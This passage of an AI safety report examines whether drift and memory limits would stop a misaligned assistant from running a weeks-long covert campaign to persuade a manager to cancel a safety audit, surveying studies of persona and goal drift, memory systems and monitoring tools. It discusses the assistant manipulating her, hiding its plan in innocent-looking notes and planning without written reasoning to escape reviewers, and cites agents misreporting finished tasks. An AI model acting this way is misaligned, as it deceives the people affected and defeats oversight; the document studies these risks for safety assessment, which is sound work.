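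A model that drifts can still do harm. In Lu and colleagues' case studies, models that had drifted presented themselves as a lonely user's only confidant and encouraged the user to withdraw from other people. This influence came from the drift itself and served no plan. A drifting assistant might fail to get the audit cancelled and still harm the manager.

The experiment is limited evidence about current products because none of the three models was a frontier model or used extended reasoning, and no real person took part in the 400 conversations.

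### Persona drift in long working sessions

*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined interactions much longer than fifteen turns, using 57 recorded sessions in which 29 volunteers had worked with AI coding agents. The researchers gave a model the record up to a chosen point and asked it a question unrelated to the work, such as what its favourite programming language was. They discarded each answer so that it could not influence the next test. A model tends to reply in a fresh chat that it has no preferences, but after a long session it may name a language.

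An AI judge scored each reply from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). Ding and colleagues compared the score after the real record with the score after meaningless filler text of the same length:

drift gap = score after filler − score after the real session

A positive gap means that the content of the session, and not just its length, has shifted the model's manner. The main comparison tested 23 models from 10 organisations at up to twelve points in the same session of 1,242 user turns. The gap was at least 0.30 for 17 of the 23. Among models tested at all twelve points, the average gap ranged from −0.15 for Command R7B, which became slightly more assistant-like, to +0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Opus 4.1, also from Anthropic, stayed close to zero. Neither the developer nor the use of extended reasoning predicted the size of the gap.

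Newer models vary at least as much in how far they drift. In a September 2026 extension, Claude Opus 5 drifted most, with a gap of +1.20, while GPT-6 barely drifted. Drift that limited a developer's last model may not limit its next one, and evidence about one company's model does not carry over to another's.

Ding and colleagues also tested whether compaction undoes the drift. When a session grows too long for the context window, coding tools compact it by replacing the older part with a summary. Across 169 compactions, the gap changed by an average of −0.03 points, too little to count as a reset by the standard the researchers had set beforehand. A summary of earlier conversations could therefore pass a changed manner on to later ones, although nobody has tested that with a person and an assistant over several weeks.

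Across the 57 sessions, drift was already present at the first measured point and declined slightly afterwards. The inability argument, however, depends on the assistant becoming less and less like the adviser the manager got used to. If its manner changes in the first hour and then stays the same, she gets used to the changed version.

The size of the effect is less certain than its pattern. The main judge found an average gap of only 0.165 points across all sessions, and five judges from different model families disagreed on whether the average was positive or negative. Their combined estimate was about 1% of the scale. They did agree on which models drifted more than others, and measurements that used no judge, such as counts of hedging phrases, also detected the shift. In the 23-model comparison, every model read a transcript from a Claude model, so the gap partly reflects how readily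 a model adopts another model's style.

These results seem to conflict with Lu and colleagues' finding that coding conversations are stable, but Lu and colleagues measured the model while it was coding, whereas Ding and colleagues interrupted the work with a personal question. If a model's character depends mostly on the latest message, drift may show only when the conversation turns personal. The manager might see a consistent assistant for weeks, then a rather different one when she mentions how tired she is.

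### How far prompts can hold a character in place

Even large drift may take little text to correct. Ding and colleagues inserted one exchange of about 78 tokens that reminded the model it was an AI assistant and showed it the expected style of answer. This brought nearly every model back close to the top of the scale. It also raised the scores of models that had hardly drifted, which suggests that the exchange has a general effect rather than one specific to drift.

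A model that plays an assigned character is harder to stabilise. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B. Each model played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. After every four turns, four AI judges rated how strongly the character's symptoms showed, from 0 to 54. With no intervention, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6 by the end of the conversation.

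Leins and colleagues tried three remedies, which slowed the drift but did not stop it. A two-sentence reminder to stay in character slowed the decline by 22% to 27%, and repeating the whole description of the character slowed it by 35% to 38%. The third remedy used a separate model to compare recent behaviour with the target and write a specific correction. It slowed the decline by 87%, although the average rating still fell from 26.6 to 18.9. Prompting at fixed intervals was not consistently better or worse than prompting only when the judges detected drift.

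The study gives the inability argument some support, because it found a large effect in recent models even in short conversations. But that support is limited to campaigns that need an unusual character. Leins and colleagues left out the ordinary default character and the mild version of the student because those showed negligible drift. The manager's assistant doesn't need to pretend to be anyone, so it can pursue the cancellation in the voice its developer trained it to use, which it is least likely to lose during ordinary work. A campaign that depended on an invented human friend would be more vulnerable to drift.

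The remedies for drift also matter for the premise that nothing else supplies the coherence a model lacks. A company might well add reminders to its assistant because customers dislike products that change their manner halfway through a conversation, and the same reminders would make a misaligned assistant more consistent.

### Where drifting conversations end up

Drift can follow a pattern. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of AI models hold 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, with one model supporting a proposal and the other opposing it. They tracked the debates by converting each reply into a point in a space where similar texts lie close together. When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversations started from a shared region and ended in a region characteristic of that model. Repeated runs returned to comparable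 regions. Ko and Geiping compare these regions to attractors, the states that a physical system settles into from many starting points.

When different models debated each other, each usually moved towards the region where its partner would have ended up alone. Ko and Geiping measured this pull on a scale from 0, where the model ends up where it would have with a copy of itself, to 1, where it has moved the full distance towards its partner's end point. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest average, 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano had the highest, 0.67. Claude's partners also began to comment more on the conversation itself, as Claude does. Some models thus resist their partners and change them, while others yield and have less influence.

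No humans took part in the experiment, so it is unclear whether the manager would influence the assistant in the same way. If she did, a malleable assistant might come to share her view of the audit, while a resistant one might keep its own. But the experiment weakens the idea that drift makes a model unpredictable, because an assistant that drifts to the same place in every conversation may look quite consistent from one week to the next.

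The debates also give some evidence that a model's manner can change while its aim stays the same. Ko and Geiping asked the models to report their position on the topic after every turn. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models moved towards neutral positions whichever side they had been assigned, but Grok 4.1 stayed strongly supportive even as its replies came to resemble those of its partner. ContextEcho gives similar evidence. The models' manner changed after long sessions, but when they had to continue the recorded task, they made better next tool calls with a real Claude session as context than with an unrelated session of the same length. Ding and colleagues attribute the gain to task information in the record, not to drift, and the gain became statistically weaker once they counted missing answers as failures. Even so, a model whose manner has drifted may still keep track of its task.

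### Goal drift in a simulated investment fund

*Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measures goal drift in a simulated investment fund, where each action clearly serves one goal or another. The model manages the fund's portfolio under instructions to pursue a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Each step is one trading quarter, in which the model receives new prices and buys or sells shares. Some shares serve the assigned goal, and the rest serve a competing goal, such as profit.

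The model then comes under pressure from news articles reporting that more profitable competitors are doing better, and from investor emails complaining about the fund's direction. None of these messages contains an instruction to change goals. In a harder version, the model has instructions to pursue the competing goal first, as a means to the main one, and to switch back once the fund reaches a certain size.

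Arike and colleagues calculated drift by comparing each run with a baseline run that had no pressure. If φ is the share of the available money that the model invests in line with its goal, then

drift through action = φ(baseline) − φ(test run)

and the score is zero if the difference is negative. A model that invests 80% of its money correctly in the baseline and 60% under pressure scores 0.2. A separate score for drift through inaction captures a failure to sell shares that no longer serve the goal.

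The 2025 experiments used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, all released in 2024, so the results describe older models. When given a simple statement of the goal, every model drifted under pressure, with drift scores from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit. Telling the models more firmly to pursue only their assigned goal greatly reduced the drift. Models had more trouble when they were temporarily switched to another goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs with goal switching, and drifted only slightly, through inaction, after as many as 64 steps.

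Claude 3.5 Sonnet's best results covered more than 100,000 tokens of context. Ten hours of continuous talk at 150 words a minute is 90,000 words, or very roughly 120,000 tokens, so the thirty contacts with the manager would produce about as much text as the best model in the earlier study had already handled. However, Arike and colleagues concluded that their environment was too simple to test such models reliably, and advised against using it to compare future ones.

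Menon and colleagues used it anyway in 2026, with modifications, because they wanted to know whether the problem had gone away. They measured drift from the state of the portfolio at each step:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (aligned − misaligned) / total

A portfolio entirely in the right shares scores 0, one entirely in the wrong shares scores 1, and one with 20% in the wrong shares scores 0.2. The original score accumulated over a run, but with this one a model can recover fully from a temporary lapse.

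Under pressure for 30 steps, every newer model showed no drift or almost none. Only GPT-4o mini, which Menon and colleagues included for comparison, drifted. They then had the newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted for 30 steps. The instructions still stated the original goal, and the new model had ten steps to return to it. Many returned only partly or not at all. In a further test, each model worked towards profit for 15 steps, then Menon and colleagues changed the instructions to the opposite goal without announcing the change.

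| Model | 30 steps under pressure | After another agent's drifted run | New goal after its own 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | almost no drift | returned to the goal | adopted it |
| GPT-5-mini | almost no drift | returned to the goal | adopted it |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | almost no drift | recognised the goal, pursued it unevenly | usually adopted it |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | almost no drift | recognised the goal, pursued it unevenly | adopted it |
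| Gemini 2.5 Flash | almost no drift | took on the drift | adopted it |
| Qwen3-235B | almost no drift | took on the drift | kept the old goal |

GPT-5.1 avoided inherited drift most consistently. In the hardest test, the models took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had pursued a temporary goal for 32 steps and then failed to switch back properly. Only GPT-5.1 reliably reached zero drift within ten steps. The other models recognised the goal and usually put new money into the right shares, but failed to sell the wrong ones.

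The setting also made a difference. In a simulated emergency department, where models had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, most models recovered well from GPT-4o mini's mistakes, with Qwen3-235B the main exception. Menon and colleagues suggest that recovery was easier because the task was simpler and only involved sorting a queue. Persuading the manager is more like running the fund than sorting the queue, because the assistant has many possible next steps.

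### Why models drift

The simplest explanation for drift is that a model spreads its attention over all the text in its context, and the original instructions make up a smaller part of that text as the conversation goes on. Leins and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which chatbots drifted from their instructions within eight rounds, and in which the researchers proposed this explanation. Leins and colleagues' own results fit it loosely, since repeating the whole character description, which puts it back near the end of the text, seemed to work better than reminding the model that the description exists. But they did not measure attention.

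Two experiments make it unlikely that models drift merely because they are far from their instructions. Arike and colleagues replaced the phase in which a model pursued the temporary goal with a single message of equal length that repeated one token, and drift fell sharply for nearly all the models. In ContextEcho, filler left models more assistant-like than a real session of the same length did. However, neither kind of filler gives a model much to attend to, so meaningful text could still cause drift by competing with the instructions for attention.

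Another explanation is that models copy patterns in their context. A model that has bought profitable shares for thirty quarters may buy them in the thirty-first because it did so before. Arike and colleagues tested this by replacing only the model's own earlier replies with random strings. This nonsense should stop a model from acting properly if it copies its context, but not if it follows its instructions. Drift rose with the number of nonsense replies. Models that had drifted more in the original experiment also tended to drift more here, but most of the correlations were not statistically significant, so the researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

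Swapping histories between models gave similar hints. GPT-4o mini kept to its goal better when it continued a run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the wrong shares for the first time when it continued a run by GPT-4o mini. The strongest evidence for copying is the inherited drift that Menon and colleagues found, because models that had been almost perfect on their own drifted once they were given a record that contained drift.

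Some apparent drift comes from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini did not fully keep to its goal when the prompt left open whether it should also sell the shares it already held, but it did so consistently once Menon and colleagues made this requirement explicit. They also tested whether models drift because they fail to prioritize the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, over user messages. When a user message contradicted the system prompt, the GPT models always followed the system prompt. Qwen3-235B did nearly as well but was still among the worst at resisting inherited drift, so failure to prioritize the system prompt cannot fully explain drift.

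Models may also lose track of who is speaking. *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) simulated conversations between two AI models, in which one sometimes begins to echo the other. Luo and Laban stored the conversation without fixed roles and, before each reply, relabelled every earlier message as the model's own or its partner's, without changing the wording or order. This reduced persona drift in all three systems they tested (GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus) and eliminated echoing in the conversations that people checked. The manager and her assistant have clearly separate roles, so this confusion probably matters less for her than for two chatbots talking to each other.

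Copying complicates the inability argument because it keeps a model on course when the goal requires more of the same behavior. Arike and colleagues say of their own results that a model under steady pressure can hold to its goal by repeating what it did before, but has trouble when it has to switch. If the assistant's record shows it speaking against the audit in every earlier conversation, copying would help it continue. But copying would also make it harder for the assistant to adapt in the week when the manager finds a good answer and the old approach stops working.

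### What drift still contributes to the inability argument

In 2024 a developer could have cited drift as a reason a model would lose a covert goal before a long campaign ended. Menon and colleagues' results make that argument hard to defend for newer models in general. A developer would now have to show that its own model drifts in conversations like the manager's, and that the drift interferes with the goal. Because models differ so much, it could not rely on evidence from other models.

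All the fund experiments put the goal in the model's instructions, which limits any such claim. Nobody instructed the assistant to want the audit cancelled, and that wish might be the result of training. Arike and colleagues list the lack of tests on such goals among the limitations of their study. A goal acquired in training would be part of the model and present at the start of every contact, so it would not get further away as the conversation grew. It might therefore drift less than an instructed goal, and could persist whatever happens in the conversation. It might also be weaker or vaguer and give way more easily. Nobody has measured which is true.

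The fund experiments also don't test whether a model loses its plan between separate conversations, which is a different weakness from drifting within one. The investors' emails in them are prepared in advance, whereas the manager would tailor her defence of the audit to what the assistant had just said. In the 2025 experiments, pressure worked best when it appealed to the model's training to be helpful and harmless. Her defence of a safety audit would be that kind of pressure, and she knows the subject.

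Drift is still a plausible obstacle to a campaign that relies on emotional closeness, an invented character or frequent changes of approach. It is a weak obstacle for an assistant that keeps its usual manner, does useful work and repeats the same suggestion whenever the subject comes up.

Developers also have good reasons to get rid of it. Lu and colleagues tested a method that they call activation capping, which prevents the model's position on the Assistant Axis from falling below a typical value τ:

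h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

If the position is below τ, the formula moves the activations up to that threshold; otherwise it leaves them unchanged. This cut harmful responses to role-play prompts by nearly 60% without reducing performance on capability tests. For a model whose default character is trustworthy, this clearly improves safety. But if the goal of canceling the audit came from the default character itself, the same technique would keep the assistant in that character as it pursued the goal.

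## Carrying one plan across separate conversations, with and without external memory

Most of the drift experiments followed a model through one continuous record that it could read back. The manager's thirty contacts are separate conversations, and a language model retains nothing from one to the next on its own. Conversations don't change its parameters, which are fixed in training, and the text in its context window is gone when the conversation ends. When the manager opens a new chat on Tuesday, the assistant can't see Monday's unless some software stored it and adds it to the new context.

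Without external memory, the assistant on Tuesday would still have any goal it acquired in training, but it would have lost its plan and everything the manager said. It would have to find out again that she is responsible for an audit and decide again how to approach her. It also would not know that she had given a good answer to the argument about cost the week before.

### How often thirty fresh starts would agree

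Suppose that each new contact picks the same strategy as the last with probability 0.9. Thirty contacts have 29 transitions between them, so the chance that all thirty agree is

0.9^29 ≈ 0.047

or about 5%. With a probability of 0.95 it is 23%, and with 0.99 it is 75%. For an even chance of full agreement, each contact would have to match the last 97.6% of the time.

This calculation assumes that each contact's strategy depends on the one before, so a switch of strategy carries over into the next conversation. A model without memory instead picks from the same set of strategies independently in each contact, so a lapse in week two has no effect on week three. Suppose it has two strategies and picks its usual one 94.7% of the time. Neighbouring contacts still use the same strategy 90% of the time, but now all thirty contacts follow the usual strategy in about 20% of campaigns. On average,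 about 28 of the thirty do.

The manager might well overlook two odd conversations out of thirty. She is more likely to notice the assistant repeating an argument she has already answered. Coherence includes adapting the steps of a plan, and a model that starts afresh in each conversation can be quite consistent without ever adapting.

### Consistent errors and random ones

How much a real model varies between fresh starts is an empirical question. The closest measurements come from Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. They wanted to know whether AI systems fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by doing things that serve no goal at all. They gave a model the same question at least 30 times, with a different random seed each time, and split its error into two parts:

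error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of the individual answers around that average. The main measure is the share of the error that comes from scatter:

error-incoherence = variance / error

A value of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, and a value of 1 means its mistakes are all inconsistent.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about safety-related attitudes. In every setting, variance made up a larger share of the error on questions the models reasoned about for longer. Longer reasoning usually means a harder question, so they also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than the median were less consistent than shorter ones but about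 equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions but no more consistent on the hardest, where the trend was noisy.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post by RobertM, objects that measuring incoherence as a ratio leaves out the size of the error. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as very incoherent even though it almost never goes wrong. The post also argues that the paper's conclusions about future misalignment do not follow from its experiments. A reply from the paper's side accepted that some of the writing overstated the implications and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name for the measure.

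For a campaign without memory, the relevant quantity is how much the assistant's answers vary across repeated attempts at one question, because thirty contacts that start from nothing are much like thirty such attempts. The study's results suggest that an approach the assistant reasons out at length will vary more from day to day than a quick habitual response. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different answer in nearly every sample to a question about being disconnected, a subject where a goal of its own might be expected to show.

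*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for the link with reasoning length. A long chain of reasoning can plausibly justify more of the available answers than a short one, so the pattern may be due more to the questions than to the models. That would weaken the hot mess paper's general claim, but it would not make the manager's assistant any steadier, because there are many defensible ways to bring up an audit and a model that thinks for a long time about which to use could end up with any of them.

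Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the study, replied to RobertM that a deceptive schemer would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about the same unwanted outcome. Hägele and colleagues believe their tasks involved no meaningful mismatch between what training rewarded and what the developers intended. They therefore did not measure how steady a model is when training has given it a wrong goal, which is the case that matters for the audit.

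They also found that averaging several answers reduces variance in proportion to the number averaged but doesn't change bias. An assistant can't hold the same conversation with someone repeatedly and average the results. With the right software, though, it could draft several approaches beforehand and use the most common one, which would make its choice of strategy steadier without any memory.

### What each step of external memory loses

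External memory lets a model start each conversation with a stored record of earlier ones. The simplest version saves every transcript and loads them all into the model's context window. The ten hours with the manager come to very roughly 120,000 tokens, which would just fit into the 128,000-token window of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and would take up a small part of the million tokens that Gemini 1.5 could handle the same year. Most memory systems store much less than the full transcripts, and they do it in steps.

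The first step is writing down what to keep, which a model does during or after a conversation, usually as a list of facts or a short summary. It drops whatever did not seem important at the time. If the manager answered a question about the audit a little too quickly, the summary will probably record that they discussed the timetable but not how she answered. The assistant also loses its own intention unless it records that too, because the transcript contains only what it said to her.

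Pruning software keeps the memory store small and current by merging duplicates, replacing outdated entries and deleting those that seem useless. If it replaces "worried about the cost of the audit" with "satisfied about the cost", the record is accurate, but the assistant can no longer tell that the person changed her mind or why.

Retrieval then selects a few entries to put into the context, typically those closest in wording or meaning to the current message. This works badly when the entry and the message are connected by cause or story. For example, the manager might mention that her director is visiting on Friday, when the entry that matters is her remark in week one that she hates looking unprepared. The two share almost no words. According to *T-Mem* (2026), items linked only in this way rank far below the few results that a standard similarity search returns.

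The model still has to use what it has retrieved. *WorldMemArena* (2026) scores memory writing, maintenance, retrieval and use separately, because a test of final success alone can't show which step failed.

Facts probably come through these steps better than intentions, promises or tone. "The audit is on the 14th" fits in a line, but the meaning of "I told her I would drop the subject" depends on who said it, how seriously, and whether it still holds. *Locomo-Plus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests part of this. In its example, a user says early on that she is preparing for an important exam and wants few distractions. Much later, she asks whether to start a new television series. A good answer depends on remembering her goal, even though she isn't asking for a fact.

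Li and colleagues had a model write such pairs, checked them by hand, and removed any whose later question resembled the earlier remark. They hid the rest in long conversations from LoCoMo, an older benchmark of factual recall. The hidden remarks conveyed a cause, a state of mind, a goal or a value. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| System | Facts | Implied causes, states, goals and values |
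|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole conversation in context | 71.8 | 26.1 |
| GPT-4o, whole conversation in context | 63.0 | 21.1 |
| GPT-4o with A-Mem, a memory system | 59.6 | 17.2 |
| GPT-4o with Mem0, a memory system | 57.2 | 15.8 |
| GPT-4o with the best plain similarity search | 45.3 | 15.6 |

With GPT-4o, no memory system did as well as supplying the whole conversation, so storing and searching notes did lose something. But the gap between the two columns is about 42 points for GPT-4o whether it has the full text or a memory system. Most of the difficulty is therefore in recognising that an old remark bears on a new question, which better storage would not fix. The categories did not include promises or tone, so the expectation for those rests on reasoning alone.

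These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. If they don't, the assistant would remember the audit's date but usually miss the connection with her hatred of looking unprepared.

### Scores on memory over many sessions

LoCoMo resembles the manager's case in that its conversations run to as many as 35 sessions, with simulated dates spanning weeks or months, according to the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026). But they contain at most about 16,000 tokens, roughly an eighth of what ten hours of talk would produce. LongMemEval, another test of recall, has 500 questions and histories that can exceed a million tokens across hundreds of sessions. It also tests whether a model detects that information has changed and whether it declines to answer when it has no basis for an answer, according to *Hippocampus* (2026).

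*MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that current memory systems score close to the maximum on these benchmarks. That is hard to reconcile with the 57% to 72% on LoCoMo's factual questions in the table above. Part of the explanation may be that Li and colleagues did not tell the models which kind of question they were answering, whereas the usual procedure does. *Memanto* (2026) cautions that, as context windows grow, high scores increasingly reflect the reasoning of the underlying model and not the design of the memory. This makes it harder to choose a memory system but matters little for a safety case, because the manager would be talking to the model and the memory together.

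A campaign also needs more than recall. He et al. built 701 tasks, averaging about seven linked parts each, in which an agent has to act on what it learned in earlier sessions. In one group, the agent plans a trip for a single traveller, and then others join one at a time. One wants dinner with Rebecca on the second day, and another wants a hotel rated at least two levels above hers. Other tasks involve buying compatible products over several sessions, searching the web under a growing list of conditions, and proving results in mathematics and physics that build on earlier ones.

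According to the survey, agents with nearly perfect LoCoMo scores drop to between 40% and 60% in MemoryArena. *MemoryLake on MemoryArena* (2026) points out that a system may recover some of the intermediate information and still miss the final objective. The benchmark counts partial progress and completion separately.

A campaign that builds on earlier contacts has the same structure, so MemoryArena is better evidence for the inability argument than any recall test. It is also a stricter test than persuading the manager would be. Its travel and shopping tasks have only one valid solution, so an agent that forgets Rebecca's hotel rating fails. There are many ways to get an audit cancelled, and an assistant that has forgotten one of the manager's objections might still succeed another way.

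### Forty conversations in a row

The only experiment close in form to a long campaign is a simulation, *Lifelong-Sotopia* (Goel and Zhu, 2025). It extended an earlier test called Sotopia, in which two AI models play characters who meet in a scene. Each character has a private goal, such as persuading the other to give to a charity, and can speak, gesture, act or leave. *Lifelong-Sotopia* chained 40 such episodes for each pair of characters, and both entered each new scene with a memory of the previous ones. Some scenes were unrelated, but in others the past mattered. For example, a character who has already given to one charity may be reluctant to give to the next.

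The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1, all from 2024. GPT-4 scored every episode from 0 to 10 for goal completion and for believability, meaning whether the character behaved naturally and in line with its profile. The judge turned out to be too generous late in the chain, when the text had become long, so Goel and Zhu added a checklist of eight failures they had seen. A character must not repeat sentences, take on the other's personality, speak against its own goal, linger after both goals are settled, recite its private goal, stall, ignore what the other says, or open as if it were still in an earlier scene. Each failure cost five points:

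believability = max(first score − 5 × items failed, 0)

The measure is harsh, since two failures are enough to wipe out a perfect score. A person checked 100 episodes for each item and mostly agreed with the judge. Agreement was lowest on lingering and on how an episode opened.

When the characters had the full text of every earlier conversation, both scores fell for all three models as the episodes went on. GPT-4o's scores fell furthest, and its believability dropped steeply in the first few episodes. The models confused themselves with the other character and mistook goals from earlier scenes for their current ones. People who played the same scenes against an AI character kept high scores throughout. These results roughly match what the inability argument implies for the manager's assistant.

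Goel and Zhu then replaced each past conversation with a 200- to 300-word summary of what had happened, which negotiating techniques had worked, and what the character had learned about the other character. With these summaries, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 stayed near the top of both scales for all 40 episodes, and Llama 3.1 declined much less than before. Summaries of the thirty contacts with the manager would total 6,000 to 9,000 words, and writing them takes no special technology.

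This seems to contradict the results of Li and colleagues, whose memory systems did worse than giving the model the full text. Two differences between the tests could explain this. Forty complete episodes are much longer than a LoCoMo conversation and contain many old goals that the model can mistake for current ones. Goel and Zhu also gave the model a summary of every episode, so it did not depend on a search to find the relevant one.

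Goel and Zhu noticed that many of the scenes could be played well without any knowledge of earlier ones, which weakens the good scores as evidence of memory. The summaries may have helped mainly by removing distracting text. To check, they wrote five harder scenes that did depend on earlier ones and placed them at the end of the chain. Believability held up, but goal completion dropped sharply for every model, while people did as well as before. Five scenes are a small sample, but the result suggests that a model can stay believable across conversations while making poor use of what it learned in earlier ones.

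The same could be true of an assistant with almost no memory, at least as far as being pleasant company goes. In single Sotopia scenes, *Shachi* (2025) reports a slightly lower goal score for an agent without memory than for one with a long memory (8.85 against 9.17). Relationship scores, however, were higher for an agent with a very short memory than for one with the full history (4.07 against 3.79). The differences are small, but they give no reason to think that rapport with the manager would suffer if the assistant forgot most of what she said.

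No one seems to have published a repeat of the 40-episode chains with 2026 models. *Social World Model for Lifelong Social Intelligence* (2026) names Lifelong-Sotopia as the closest related work, but it instead studies how a model's social abilities change when it trains in a simulated social world. MemoryArena suggests that models newer than those of 2024 still have difficulty acting on old information. It is unknown whether they still have this difficulty in conversation, where the earlier tasks were much easier.

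### Two weeks with agents that keep their own files

Simulated episodes have clear beginnings and ends. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes a less tidy test from February 2026, in which twenty researchers spent two weeks talking to six agents in a live laboratory environment and trying to make them fail. Four of the agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. All six used OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a model to files, tools, timers and messaging services.

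OpenClaw's memory is a set of ordinary text files. Some describe the agent's persona, its instructions and its user, and the framework puts these into the context at every turn. The agent also has a long-term memory file that it curates, a log for each day, and a search tool. Before the framework compresses a long conversation, it prompts the agent to save anything important. The agent can edit all of these files, including its instructions.

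An agent equipped like this has what it would need to continue a campaign between contacts, but these agents hardly used it that way. They could have listed next steps in a file that the framework opens every half hour, but they rarely or never did, and they usually asked their human operators for detailed instructions even when told to act on their own. One agent, told to check its email and respond when appropriate, answered the same messages repeatedly because its instructions didn't specify when to stop. Over several days, its operators first asked it to invent a way of keeping track and finally restricted it to unread mail. An agent with this problem would also struggle to keep track of which arguments it had already tried on the manager.

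Some agents also reported finishing tasks when the state of the system showed otherwise. If a report like that goes into the daily log, the next session starts from a false record.

The test supports the inability argument only weakly. Shapira and colleagues looked for examples of failure and did not estimate how often failures occur. The software was new, and before an upgrade on 10 February, scheduled tasks often failed to run. The agents habitually waited for instructions, but nobody had given them a long-term aim of their own, and they might behave differently with a goal they were inclined to pursue.

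### Memory that changes without anyone noticing

In a separate study of OpenClaw, memory did change the agent's future behaviour, or at least the notes that guide it. In *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary use can make an agent's stored files less safe when nobody is attacking it. They wrote 350 test conversations. Seventy consisted of 24 turns of routine help, and the other 280 added one planted instruction to the same material. They ran each conversation with Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.4, MiniMax M2.7 and Grok 4.20, then examined how the agent had edited its files.

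For each changed file they rated, from 0 to 3, how far the edit weakened the need for permission, widened the use of tools, and removed checks on independent action. Then

harm score of a file = weight × (sum of the three ratings) / 3

The weight is 3 for core files such as long-term memory and standing instructions, 2 for files about identity and the user, and 1 for the rest. The total is the sum of the scores for all changed files. A single core file rated 2 on each count would therefore score 6.

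Routine conversations produced average scores from 3.9 for Grok 4.20 to 6.7 for MiniMax M2.7. A planted instruction raised the scores only slightly. For Kimi K2.5, the worst type of planted instruction scored 4.64, against 4.52 for routine chat. Most of the risky edits were in the memory files. Conversations that Xu and colleagues expanded from 50 real chats gave lower scores, but risky edits still occurred with all four models.

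The assistant may overgeneralise from a single instruction. If the manager says one busy afternoon that it needn't check with her before sending an update, it may store this as a standing preference. It saves the note without any plan, but a misaligned assistant that later read it would have a permission she never meant to give.

Anyone who argues that memory degrades too much over time to hold a campaign together has to specify how it degrades, because some errors would throw the assistant off course, while those that Xu and colleagues looked for make it freer to act. Their scores are also only a proxy, since they are based on the stored text and not on what the assistant did later. When seven people rated 40 of the edits, the score flagged 87% of those that a majority considered risky, but it also often flagged edits that people thought minor.

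Stored notes also make mistakes last. When each contact builds on the one before, as the 5% calculation assumed, a wrong note in week two still affects the contacts in week five, whereas without memory the error would end with the conversation. This is consistent with the investment-fund experiments, in which newer models inherited goal drift from another agent's record, and with the persona drift that survived compaction.

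### A plan on file can be read

External memory can also expose a misaligned assistant's plan. If the assistant has to write down that it wants the audit cancelled and means to try the director's visit next, anybody with access to the file can read that. OpenClaw stores these files as plain text on the owner's machine. A company that runs an assistant for its staff could keep a copy of every note and every change.

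Xu and colleagues built StateGuard, a tool that compares the memory files before and after each interaction, has other models examine the changes, and rolls back those judged dangerous. With three models voting, it cut the average harm score to 0.14 or less for all four agents and cost less than half a cent per run. But its false-positive rates were 49% to 61%, so it would discard many harmless notes unless someone asked the user to confirm them. It also looks for changes in permissions, tool use and independence, so a note about how to talk to someone is outside its scope.

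The assistant could also keep notes that look innocent, such as "finds the audit expensive", "hates looking unprepared" and "director visits on Friday". A good assistant would record the same sort of thing about any manager. An auditor would find no plan in these notes, because the assistant would form one only after reading them at the start of the next contact. It would then have to work out the plan without writing it down, or else write it where the company can see it.

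Models used to be able to work out very little without written reasoning. *Think Fast*, which used its own set of tasks, put GPT-5.5's 50% horizon at three minutes of human working time. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a rough figure of 15 to 40 minutes for GPT-6 Astra, which scored too high on many of the tasks for a firm estimate. Those tasks are mostly puzzles, mathematics and code, but a person with a page of notes about a manager would probably need less than forty minutes to decide what to say to her next.

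A plan that develops over six weeks is harder to rebuild from innocent notes, because the assistant must also remember why it chose its last step. If the notes omit that reason, the assistant has to plan afresh in each conversation, though with better information. Recording the reason makes the campaign depend on nobody reading the file. A developer who relies on the notes being read is no longer claiming that the model cannot run the campaign, and needs evidence that someone reads them and would recognise a plan.

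## Scaffolding that keeps the plan outside the model, tested on people over days and weeks

External memory gives a model a record of what has already happened. Scaffolding can also give it the next step of a plan, so the model doesn't have to maintain the plan itself between conversations and only has to stay coherent for a day at a time.

Such software generally has four parts. A persona file defines who the AI is meant to be, an agenda sets a purpose for each day, summaries record past days, and a scheduler determines when the AI starts or resumes a conversation. Each morning the software puts the persona, the day's purpose and the summaries at the start of the model's context. At the end of each day, a model writes a new summary.

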